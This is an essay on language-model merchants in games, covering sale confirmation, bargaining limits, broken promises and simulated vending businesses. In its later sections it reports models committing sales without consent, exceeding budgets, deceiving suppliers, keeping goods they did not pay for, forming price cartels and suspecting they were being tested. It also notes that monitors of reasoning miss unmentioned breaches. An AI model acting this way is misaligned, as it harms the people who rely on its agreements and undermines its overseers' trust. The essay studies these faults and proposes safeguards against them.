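Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost every total right without a marker, but the researchers could not switch off its reasoning. It took an average of 27.7 seconds to make an offer in the first study and 21.2 in the second, compared with 2.3 and 2.4 seconds for 2.5 Flash with the marker. Few players would wait 20 seconds for a price. The reasoning also used 2,399 tokens per offer in the first study and 1,575 in the second, several times the length of the reply, and a studio that rents its models normally pays for those tokens.

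Ordinary shop sums are therefore now mainly a matter of cost and speed. Some models could already do them reliably in 2025, and newer ones will probably do them faster. But games tend to use small, fast models, and even a cheap model doesn't need to add up a bill when the engine can do it almost instantly and at practically no cost.

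## Sales completed without the player's confirmation

A merchant that takes the player's money before the player has agreed to pay makes a procedural error. Games without language models have had this problem too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that *Fortnite* players could be charged after a single button press, for instance when they hit the wrong button while trying to preview an item. Epic, the game's developer, received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. The FTC quotes a parent as saying that most other games have clear steps before a purchase. Epic paid $245 million in a settlement with the FTC that also covered purchases by children.

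Those purchases cost real money, but losing game coins can still waste hours of play. The online role-playing game *RuneScape* added a confirmation screen to trades between players on 27 November 2001, according to the RuneScape Classic Wiki. RuneScape's *trade scam warning* describes one scam that this screen guards against, in which a cheat offers 4 million coins, then changes the offer to 400,000 just as the other player presses "accept".

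Trade in games usually follows a fixed order. The merchant shows its goods, offers some of them at a price, perhaps negotiates, asks for confirmation and completes the sale. Confirmation comes after negotiation so that the player agrees to the final terms, and the sale comes last because it changes the game record. In a menu, the programmer builds this order into the screens, and the player has to pass through each one to reach the last. A merchant run by a language model trades through conversation, which has no screens, so it has to keep track of the stage of the sale in some other way.

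### One phrase with two meanings

Kim and colleagues at SayBerryGames use the reply "That sounds good!" to show why the stage of a sale matters. If a player says it when the merchant has just described an axe, the player is interested, and the merchant should name a price. If the merchant has just named a price, the player is accepting it, and the merchant should ask for confirmation. A merchant that confuses the two might try to sell an axe before the player has heard its price.

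Even a merchant that understands the player correctly can fail to ask for confirmation. When a player says "I'll buy it", the obvious way to help is to hand over the axe. The rule requires the merchant to ask the player to confirm first, even though the player seems to have done so already.

### Writing down the stage

The team's solution, which it tests in *Aligning Large Language Models with Procedural Rules*, is called Autoregressive State-Tracking Prompting. "Autoregressive" means that each piece of text a model generates depends on the text before it. The merchant labels every reply with the current stage, or state. Two of the labels cover casual conversation and saying goodbye, and the other five cover trade:

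| State | What the merchant does | When it may begin |
|---|---|---|
| SHOW_ITEMS | Describes goods in stock | At any time |
| OFFER_SELL | Gives prices and a total | When the player wants to buy something or changes the order |
| NEGOTIATE | Responds to haggling | After an offer or earlier haggling |
| FINAL_CHECK | Asks the player to confirm the purchase | After an offer or haggling, if the player responds positively |
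| COMMIT_SALE | Completes the sale | After a final check, if the player responds positively |

Most of these rules are flexible, and a player can return to haggling or add an item at any point. But the last state, COMMIT_SALE, can only come directly after FINAL_CHECK, however eager the player sounds.

The prompt has four elements that help the model to follow this rule:

1. It defines each state and describes how the merchant should behave in it.
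2. Beside each definition, it gives the conditions for entering that state.
3. It tells the model to identify the previous trade state from the conversation history before doing anything else.
4. It requires the model to write that previous state in the first field of its reply.

In one test conversation, a customer asks for several items, but of these the shop stocks only the axes and shields. The merchant offers four of each for 1,720 gold (OFFER_SELL). The customer proposes 1,500, and the merchant refuses (NEGOTIATE). The customer then adds two healing potions and proposes 1,800 for everything. Because the order has changed, the merchant goes back to OFFER_SELL and asks for 1,820.

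The customer agrees to pay 1,820. A merchant without the strict rule might now take the money. Under the method, the model starts its reply by recording that the previous state was OFFER_SELL, which rules out a sale. So it moves to FINAL_CHECK, lists the goods and the total, and asks whether the customer will take them. When the customer says yes, the model records FINAL_CHECK as the previous state and may complete the sale.

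### What each element contributed

The researchers removed elements from the prompt to see which mattered. They used the two scenarios from their trading experiments, in which the customer asks either for particular items or for advice, and measured the share of completed sales that directly followed a final check. To compare the prompts on equal numbers, they counted 218 sales in the first scenario and 274 in the second. The numbers in brackets are the sales that skipped the check, calculated here from the percentages.

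| Prompt | Particular items | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| State definitions only | 84.4% (34) | 78.1% (60) |
| Definitions and transition rules | 97.7% (5) | 92.0% (22) |
| The same, plus "identify the previous state" | 93.6% (14) | 76.6% (64) |
| Definitions and rules, plus writing the previous state down | 99.5% (1) | 98.5% (4) |
| Full method | 100% (0) | 99.6% (1) |
| Definitions and rules, plus step-by-step reasoning | 98.2% (4) | 89.4% (29) |
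| AutoTOD | 51.4% (106) | 46.0% (148) |
| AutoTOD with all four elements | 95.0% (11) | 96.4% (10) |

Even the simplest prompt told the merchant to ask for confirmation and not to skip the question, but the merchant skipped it in 94 of 492 sales (19%). Adding "always confirm before selling" to a prompt may therefore not be enough to prevent unconfirmed sales.

Telling the model to identify the previous state didn't help, and in the advice scenario it nearly tripled the number of skipped checks. The researchers suspect that the instruction introduced ambiguity without making the model act on it. It may also have failed because the model had nowhere to write down the previous state. The team had switched off the model's reasoning, and the reply format had no field for the previous state, so the model could go straight to choosing the new one. With such a field, the model has to write, say,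 OFFER_SELL before it chooses, and can refer to it while choosing. Writing out intermediate results helps with arithmetic for the same reason.

The identification instruction may be unnecessary. The full method skipped one check in 492 sales, while the version that only required writing the state down skipped five, a difference that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues tested an earlier version of the full method on 88 sales per scenario, and it reached 97.7% in both scenarios.

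Step-by-step reasoning did about as well as the plain transition rules, but this was not a fair test of it. The prompt told the model to reason in the "npc_thoughts" field, which comes after the field for the new state in the reply format. If the model filled in the fields in order, it chose COMMIT_SALE before it began to reason. The researchers blame the general wording of the instruction, but the position of the field could explain the result just as well. Moving the field to the top of the reply would show which explanation is right.

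AutoTOD's scores also need careful interpretation. The original AutoTOD is a method for conversations with a practical goal, such as booking a hotel, and divides the job into sub-tasks for the model to choose from. The SayBerryGames team put its own state definitions into that layout but left out the transition rules. The scores are therefore fairly compared with the first row of the table, and this comparison suggests that presenting the stages as separate tasks makes a model more likely to skip one.

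A sale that skips the required check can also be one the customer wanted. In the printed AutoTOD example, the customer agrees to buy the pickaxes, an axe and a lantern for 1,960 gold, and the merchant breaks the rule by completing the sale at once. However, the customer had named both the goods and the price. The full method's single failure was just as harmless. The merchant had quoted 130 gold for an axe and asked whether the customer wanted only that, and the customer said yes. The model apparently treated this offer as the final check because it sounded so much like one.

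### How other models handle confirmation

All of these results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured similar behaviour in other models acting as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The written policy required the agents to get the customer's explicit consent before making any change to the database, and a language-model judge checked whether they had.

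| Model | Changes with prior consent, airline | Changes with prior consent, shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.2% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.8% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% |

For the strongest models, a plainly written rule is now almost enough to prevent sales the player hasn't confirmed. Small models vary widely, and size doesn't explain all of the variation, since gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B behave differently even though gpt-oss-20b is not much larger. A studio therefore has to test the model it plans to use.

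A test also has to check for consent. The benchmark behind these figures scores the final state of the database and doesn't check whether the customer agreed. In the shop, 50.5% of Qwen3-14B's changes belonged to tasks that the benchmark marked as successful, but only 34.2% of all its changes had consent. At least 16% of its changes were therefore made without consent in tasks marked as successful.

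Tests need to observe what a model does, because it may act differently from how it says it would. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models everyday tasks such as deleting files and editing calendars. When the models judged a proposed action, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user's permission 47.5% of the time. When it had to carry out the same tasks with tools, it asked in only 4.2% of cases. The other nine models also asked less often when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is uncertain. These tasks left the model to decide whether it needed permission. On separate cases with an explicit written rule, the three models tested scored between 97.3% and 100%.

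### Leaving the rule to the engine

Checking this rule doesn't require a language model at all. Every reply from the SayBerryGames merchant carries a state label, and the game keeps the labels in the conversation history. Before completing a sale, the engine could look up the previous one:

```
if state == "COMMIT_SALE" and previous_state != "FINAL_CHECK":
    refuse_sale()
```

With this check, every prompt in the ablation table would score 100%, including AutoTOD's. The extra comparison would add almost no computation, because the engine has to read each reply and move the coins anyway. This weakens the advantage the researchers claim for their method, which is that it needs no external system to manage the states.

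The engine guarantees that a sale which breaks the rule doesn't go through, but the prompt is still useful because it keeps refusals rare. When the engine refuses a sale, the model has already written a line such as "A fine trade." The game has to discard that line and either call the model again, which takes another couple of seconds, or show a fixed question. This would happen in about one sale in five with state definitions alone, but would have happened once in 492 sales with the full method.

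Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, show how strict enforcement works on a larger scale. Their software checks every function call against a written policy before the call runs. They tested it with five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. It stopped 338 attempts to change data without the customer's confirmation. *LEANGUARD* also includes a mathematical proof that the software applies the policy as written, though not that the policy is right.

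Enforcing the rules lowered the share of shop tasks the agents completed from 73.9% to 66.0%, even when each refusal came with an explanation. Part of this drop may come from a rule that was stricter than the shop's own policy and accounted for 158 of the stopped calls. The agents also recovered poorly from refusals. After a refusal without an explanation, they repeated the blocked call 30% of the time. Naming the broken rule and adding a hint cut this to 22%.

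When a sale lacks confirmation, the game engine can prompt the player to confirm it rather than rely on the model to recover. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for office software, in which the system pauses before a sensitive action and resumes only after approval.

### Confirmations that the model infers wrongly

If the engine's only record of the confirmation is the model's own label, the engine can check the order of the labels but not what the player meant. Suppose the ship's chandler asks whether to pack three flasks of oil for 54 coins, and the player replies, "Sure, if it burns without smoke." The model may treat this as a yes and return COMMIT_SALE. The previous label is FINAL_CHECK, so the engine lets the sale through. It would also let the sale through if the model had written FINAL_CHECK in the state field without asking the player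 the question.

The trading experiments hardly tested how the merchant treats a player who hesitates, jokes or changes the subject. Across 600 conversations with the full method, the merchant made 511 final checks and moved straight to a sale after 510 of them, presumably because the simulated customer said yes nearly every time.

*LEANGUARD* has the same weakness, because its proof doesn't cover the step from free conversation to a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model determined from the dialogue whether the customer had confirmed, and it was sometimes wrong. One of the approvals it recorded left out the customer's payment limit. Another model, used as a judge, flagged 182 of the calls that the software had allowed, and 71 of those flags concerned consent that the software had on record. The judge also made mistakes, but some of the 71 flags were probably valid.

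Clearer questions reduce the problem. In Pochampally's tests, the reply to every question was "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent acted in 97.5% of cases after simply asking permission, but in only 65% after offering an alternative, because "yes" doesn't make clear which option the user wants. The chandler should therefore ask whether the player wants three flasks of oil for 54 coins, not whether they would like the oil or a lantern. It also has to ask before it acts. Under the grading rules of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, telling a caller what the agent has done doesn't count as getting confirmation.

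A button on the panel that displays the binding terms removes the need to interpret the player's answer, because only pressing it counts as consent. Under Sankar and colleagues' rules, which carry over well to a shop, a valid confirmation applies to one exact action, works only once and lapses if the relevant data changes. If another player buys two of the chandler's five flasks while the panel is open, the engine should check the order again and ask the player to press the button again. The button also has to be hard to press by accident, as the *Fortnite* case shows.

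A confirmation button won't help a player who presses it without reading, and it interrupts the conversation that the studio added a language model to create. For a two-coin lamp wick, a spoken yes is probably enough, especially if the player can return the wick for a full refund. The studio could require the button only above a set price, as long as the game engine, not the model, applies that limit.

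## Bad deals and broken agreements among agents that trade for themselves

A confirmation button ensures that the player has agreed to a sale, but the sale may still be bad for the shop. If the ship's chandler pays 15 coins for a flask of oil and offers to sell it for 12, the player will gladly accept. The risk grows when a developer gives a character its own money, a goal, and the freedom to decide what to buy, sell and promise. A travelling trader might stock up in one port and sell in the next, or a hired companion might spend the player's coins. Such a character can make a bad deal by exceeding a limit in its instructions or by paying more than it needs to. It can also break an agreement it has made.

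Most of the evidence on these errors comes from simulated markets, not from games with human players. In the studies below, language models deal only with each other or with ordinary software. Apart from Project Vend, in which Claude ran an office shop at a loss, there is little evidence of how such agents treat real customers.

### Buyers and sellers that exceed their limits

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models bargain over real cars, electronic devices and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the buyer knew its budget and only the seller knew the wholesale price, which GPT-4o had estimated. They instructed the buyer to get the lowest price it could and reject anything over budget, and the seller to get the highest price it could and never go below wholesale. GPT-4o also extracted the latest price from each exchange and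 judged whether the buyer had accepted, had rejected or was still bargaining. A negotiation that reached 30 rounds counted as a rejection.

The team gave the buyer five different budgets for each product. For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596, they work out as follows:

| Budget | Amount for the Camry | Can both agents respect their limits? |
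|---|---|---|
| High (retail plus 20%) | $32,394 | Yes |
| Retail | $26,995 | Yes |
| Middle (halfway from wholesale to retail) | $24,295.50 | Yes |
| Wholesale | $21,596 | Only at exactly $21,596 |
| Low (wholesale minus 20%) | $17,276.80 | No |

With the low budget, the only correct outcome is no deal. Any sale breaks at least one agent's limit, and a sale at $19,000 breaks both.

Nine models played each role against every model, including themselves, over 50 products. That makes 2,250 negotiations per model in each role. The table gives the share of all negotiations, including those without a deal, that ended in a violation:

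| Model | As buyer, paid more than its budget | As seller, sold below wholesale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The weakest models did worse than these averages suggest when the buyer's budget was tight. No buyer exceeded a high or retail budget, so all of Qwen2.5-7B's budget violations occurred at the other three levels, where it overspent in almost 20% of negotiations. As a seller facing a low-budget buyer, it sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of cases. Even o4-mini sometimes sold below wholesale to low-budget buyers, though it never did so at any other budget level. The figures also understate how often completed sales were below cost for sellers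 that rarely closed a deal. GPT-4o-mini was one of these, so more than 1.79% of its sales were below cost.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price even though they knew what it was, mostly when they had the high budget. Zhu and colleagues call this overpayment and measure it as a share of completed deals. Only the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided it entirely. In the transcripts the team examined, the seller often asked early how much the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, the seller quoted a price close to that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting.

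Zhu and colleagues treat this as disobedience, because the prompt told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary. However, that rule appears only in the shorter of the two prompt versions printed in the paper. The full version forbids revealing "internal thoughts or strategy", which a model might not take to include its budget. The team also didn't run the same negotiations with disclosure blocked, so the transcripts suggest a cause but don't measure its effect. A cautious developer can still leave unneeded figures out of the prompt. A companion sent to buy rope doesn't need to know that the player owns 4,000 coins, and it can't reveal that figure if it was never given it.

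Buyers also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest. Some of that gap comes from the design, since a buyer with the middle budget can't afford the Camry without a 10% discount. The rest may come from buyers tending to accept the first price that fits their budget.

Other negotiations ended in what Zhu and colleagues call a deadlock, where the agents use all 30 rounds without agreeing or explicitly giving up. Weak models acting as buyers with low budgets were the most prone to this, especially Qwen2.5-7B, and they often kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price. In a game, a deadlock would add to the cost of model calls, and the player would see two characters repeating themselves.

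The choice of seller affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, whereas changing the seller with GPT-3.5 as the buyer moved it by up to 14.9 points. The study didn't test haggling with humans, but if the same holds there, a studio that uses a weak model as a shopkeeper will sell a lot of stock at low prices.

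### A bargaining partner made of ordinary code

When two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell whether a poor price comes from a weak seller or a tough buyer. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty with TERMS-Bench, a benchmark released in May 2026 that replaces one of the two models with a program. The program has a hidden price limit, a hidden degree of urgency and a hidden stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas determine its offers, and GPT-5.2 only puts them into words. Since every tested model faces the same 1,800 situations, differences in the results come from the models.

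Suppose the chandler won't sell a flask below 15 coins and the customer won't pay more than 20. Any price from 15 to 20 leaves both at least as well off as no deal, and they divide a gain of five coins between them. A chandler that sells at 18 gets three of the five, or 60%. TERMS-Bench averages this share over all situations in which a deal is possible, counting a failed negotiation as zero. In a third of the benchmark's situations, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so the agent should walk away.

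The benchmark also counts critical violations. These are prices outside the permitted range, moves beyond the agent's own price limit, and invalid actions, such as accepting before the other side has made an offer. The table shows seven of the 13 models and one simple rule, which at each turn gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit:

| Agent | Deals closed when possible | Share of the available gain | Situations with a critical violation |
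|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 1.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60.4% | 2.06% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 1.50% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0% |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 0% |

Seven of the 13 models had no critical violations, and only one of the 7,800 impossible situations ended in a deal. Strong models from 2026 have therefore nearly stopped breaking explicit price limits. But models that close more deals do not necessarily get better prices. Doubao closed the most deals but kept far less of the gain than Claude Opus 4.6.

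GPT-4o-mini never broke a rule, but it did less than half as well as a one-line strategy. This matters because games often run on models of about this size. Telling it the program's hidden limit, urgency and stance didn't help much. Its failure to turn that information into better offers accounted for 98% of its shortfall against a near-ideal strategy.

All 13 models also gained less on average when the program's messages revealed a friendly or threatening stance than when they were uninformative, although the difference was clearly more than chance for only nine. Knowing the program's stance should have helped the models. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford think that warm messages instead led them to concede too much and that pressure made their behaviour brittle. A player who is polite to a merchant might therefore get a better price without meaning to exploit it.

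In a further test, the Stanford team gave models a business to run, with shipping costs, overheads and resale values. Here GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. That looks odd beside its clean record on price limits. One likely reason is that an agent in the main test receives its limit as a single number, while a merchant with several costs has to work it out:

highest price worth paying = resale value − shipping cost per item − overheads ÷ number of items

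If a trader can resell rope at 10 coins a coil, pays 2 coins a coil for carriage and has 20 coins of overheads on a load of ten coils, it should pay no more than 6 coins a coil. The engine can calculate this limit and give it to the model.

Small losses add up when an agent carries its balance from one deal to the next. The researchers chained deals into longer sessions and charged running costs. The five strongest models survived every session and finished with average balances of $380 to $443. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half its sessions and finished with about $21 on average. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of four sessions. Four sessions are too few to say much about any model's risk of bankruptcy.

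### Promises broken without comment

Overpaying harms the agent or its owner, whereas breaking an agreement harms somebody who relied on it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six short economic games in which players announce what they will do and then choose in private. The games involve volunteering for a costly task, splitting a restaurant bill, avoiding a crowded bar, sharing a fishery, paying into a common fund and contributing to a joint project. On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of situations. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and hardly changed as the group grew from three players to five.

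Whether breaking a promise harms other players depends on the game. In the joint project, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three dollars times the lowest effort in the group, minus two dollars times its own. Suppose a model has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 2. Keeping the promise earns the model 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4 dollars. Dropping to 2 earns it 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2 dollars, and nobody else loses anything because the lowest effort is still 2.

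In the common fund, players can each contribute up to five tokens. The game multiplies the total by 1.5 and shares it equally. In a group of five, a model that promised five tokens and contributes none gains 3.5 tokens, while each of the others loses 1.5. Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by these effects, and counted how often models broke one when the situation offered the chance:

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
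|---|---|
| The model gains and the group doesn't lose | 72.9% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The group gains and the model doesn't | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

The study's design gives a baseline for the headline figure. Because the researchers assigned announcements equally across all options, a player that ignored its announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options. The average over the six games is 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate, so its choices look like those of a player that ignored its promises. The overall average of 56.6% is below the baseline, so promises seem to have had some influence on other models, but not much.

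Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and score each from 1 (no mention of the promise) to 5 (strategic thinking about the breach, for example that nobody would see it). For most models, the majority of broken promises scored low. The team concludes that models usually break promises because they pursue the payoff without reflecting on the promise, not because they plan to deceive. However, the team had asked the models for only "brief reasoning", so some may have left out the promise to save words.

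The 56.6% may not carry over to a developer's game, because the models had not chosen their promises, the prompt told them to maximise their payout, and no later round gave anyone the chance to retaliate. A model that chooses its own announcement can announce what it means to do, so the result doesn't support Shi and colleagues' argument that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. The result on awareness is more useful. A monitor that searches a merchant's reasoning for signs of betrayal will miss most broken promises if the reasoning never mentions them, so the tester has to compare the merchant's actions with a record of what it agreed to.

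### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs, which helped to run Claude's office shop, also tests models in a simulated business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with complaints, and some suppliers try to cheat it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model also faces daily fees and disruptions. TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an agent has far more chances to make and break agreements than a merchant in a four-line negotiation.

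In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The competitors in the July 2026 round were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), each knew that the others were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms. They could also write to a management address, which always sent an automatic-sounding reply that the report had been received and might or might not lead to action, but management never intervened.

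All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it because it considered this competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

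Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over the whole contest, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts are hard to compare without the number of agreements each model made, because an agent that makes more deals has more to break. They also don't show that breaking agreements earned a model more money. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5's average of $11,182, the highest of any model up to then, came from the solo version, although Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both attribute it to the contest.

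The price floor is an awkward example of a broken agreement because the agreement was a cartel. Customers paid more while the models kept to it and slightly less once Sol broke it. Similarly, if two shopkeepers in a game agree to fix their prices, the player is worse off when they keep the agreement. A tester therefore has to record whether the agent kept an agreement, who made it, and whether the designer wanted such agreements.

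Newer models behave differently but not clearly better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three colluded with competitors and that all three deceived suppliers. The next table sets average earnings in the solo version beside the conduct that Andon Labs or the press reported in either version:

| Model | Average final balance, solo | Reported conduct |
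|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 | Deception and attempts to gain power |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | The same |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less than Opus 4.7 | Fewer price cartels and no deception found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Broke 11 agreements, invented supplier bids, ignored complaints that called for refunds |
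| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Futurism, and the assessment of Opus 4.8 comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each balance is an average of only five or six runs, and individual runs vary by a thousand dollars or more, so small differences in rank mean little. The descriptions of conduct are even weaker evidence, because they show only what a model did at least once and, without a common count, don't establish which model is the most dishonest.

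The misconduct towards suppliers could take similar forms in a game. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and a trader NPC could do the same to a player who hands over a pelt before receiving the coins. Opus 5.5 contradicted suppliers about terms already agreed. If an NPC did this to a player, the player's only evidence would be the chat history.

A studio should also test such characters together, not only one at a time. In the July contest, Opus 5 went below the agreed price of $2.15 after Sol had done so, and it might have kept to the price if its competitor had. Likewise, a merchant that keeps its agreements in a test with no competitors may break them once a rival has broken one.

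### Were the agents only doing as they were told?

A sceptic can say that none of this is misbehaviour. Andon Labs instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. Models in the promise experiment were told to maximise their payout and were never asked to keep their word. An agent that follows such instructions ruthlessly is doing its job, and may be doing it very well in a game where ruthlessness is expected, such as one about pirates.

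The objection is strong for the promise experiment, where the instructions covered only the payoff. It fails for the buyers and sellers that Zhu and colleagues tested, because those models were given the budget or the wholesale price as a firm limit. The models that broke the limit went against both their instructions and their goal.

The vending contests fall in between. The goal encourages sharp practice, but it doesn't determine how a model will act, because models with the same goal acted differently. In an earlier Arena, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7. It refunded every customer with a faulty item and quoted real prices to suppliers, while Opus 4.7 refunded nobody and invented quotes. GPT-5.5 did join price cartels, but its result shows that an agent pursuing the same goal can earn more with much less deceit.

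Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests a partial explanation, which is that training can reward models for bad conduct, but they avoid thinking of themselves as bad, so they make excuses for what they do. This is an interpretation of transcripts that nobody has tested directly. If it is right, a merchant's explanation for keeping a player's deposit will be a poor guide to whether it should have kept it.

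When a merchant keeps a player's deposit, it hardly matters to the developer whether the model or the goal is to blame, because the player acted in good faith and lost money either way. "Make a profit" is a natural line to put in a merchant's prompt, and few designers who write it mean to allow this. If the designer does want a treacherous pirate, the player needs the same safeguards as for a planned lie in a detective game, such as a warning they could have noticed or some way to get the money back.

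Another objection is that the models may have known they were being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 clearly did in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it recalled details from the paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were exam questions. It also placed only small orders, which kept it from getting wholesale prices. A model that suspects it is being tested provides little evidence of how it would run a real shop.

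The problem is less serious for games, because a model playing a merchant in a fantasy harbour is also in a simulation, and a capable model will easily recognise that. If models behave worse when they believe that nothing is real, the vending results may predict their conduct in games better than their conduct in business. Fable 5.2's knowledge of one particular benchmark and its habit of treating every customer as an examiner would not carry over to games.

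### Why stronger models may not solve it

Stronger models add up bills more reliably and are better at sticking to a price limit. Mistakes in either task benefit nobody. A merchant that sells below cost fails at its own goal, so training that makes it better at reaching goals will tend to remove the fault. Among the models that Zhu and colleagues compared, the better negotiators generally had fewer anomalies of all kinds.

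Unlike making a bad deal, breaking an agreement can be the best way for an agent to reach its goal, and a more capable agent is more likely to notice the opportunity. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest promises in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, but partly because it overlooked ways to gain, probably through poor arithmetic. In the joint-project game, it stuck with its announcement in about 80% of all decisions although a different choice would have benefited it more and harmed nobody. GPT-5-mini never missed such a chance.

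In the vending results, honesty doesn't steadily improve with capability either. Earnings nearly doubled between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and GPT-6 Sol in September, but the later model still cheated its suppliers. GPT-5.5 shows that a capable model need not be dishonest. Whether a model honours its agreements seems to depend on how its developer trained it and on the instructions in its prompt, and a studio can't learn about either from a general ranking of models.

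### Making limits and agreements binding

The game engine can prevent several of these faults by rejecting any sale below a minimum price and any purchase above a budget, whatever the model has said. Such a check would have stopped Qwen2.5-7B from selling cars at a loss, though the model could still have bargained badly within its limits. As with gifts, the engine needs to check an offer before the character speaks it.

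A game could also improve its prices by copying the bargaining partner in TERMS-Bench, where ordinary code decides each offer and the language model only puts it into words. Since even the 30% rule captured twice as much of the gain as GPT-4o-mini, a studio with a small model would probably get a better merchant this way. The merchant would also be more predictable, and players might work out the formula. The game could add some randomness to the prices, as TERMS-Bench does.

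The engine needs to enter agreements in the game record. If the chandler promises to hold two flasks until evening, the engine can reserve them as it does an approved gift, with the player's name and a time limit. The chandler then cannot sell them to anyone else, even if a later customer offers double. For an exchange between two characters, the engine can hold the pelt and the coins until it has both, then swap them, which would have stopped GPT-6 Sol from keeping goods without paying.

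The designer still has to choose which kinds of agreement the engine will enforce. If the engine accepted any terms, three shopkeepers could register a minimum price of $2.15, and it would enforce their cartel for as long as the game ran.

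## Separating the model's own errors from those a player provokes

Kim and colleagues left attacks by malicious users out of their discussion of MART's errors, but their example of a giveaway shows how hard it is to separate a model's own errors from those a player provokes. The merchant offered the free pouch as "one final sweetener" after some bargaining. The simulated customer was only haggling, as instructed, but the merchant might never have made the offer without that pressure.

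### Three kinds of player

A player acting in good faith is trying to play the game, for example to buy rope, but may still haggle, lose patience or misremember what a quest required.

A playful player wants to see what the character will do. PC Gamer quotes a *Where Winds Meet* player who convinced a guard named Zhao Dali that he had fathered a child. The player asked whether anyone else had broken him "just to see if you could". Another player asked Zhao Dali what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. He suggested frying the potatoes, but pointed out that ketchup wasn't available in Song dynasty China. Potatoes, which come from the Americas, weren't available either. The question was presumably a joke, but somebody who knew little about Chinese history could have asked it seriously and received the same wrong answer.

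A hostile player sets out to defeat the character, usually to get something the rules don't allow.

All three can type the same sentence, which makes them hard for a tester to tell apart. Even an outright lie doesn't prove hostility, because some designers intend players to lie. According to All Things How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners*, a player guide, the hint for an officer named Li Laizuo is to pose as a leader of his order.

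### Rewards for unfinished tasks

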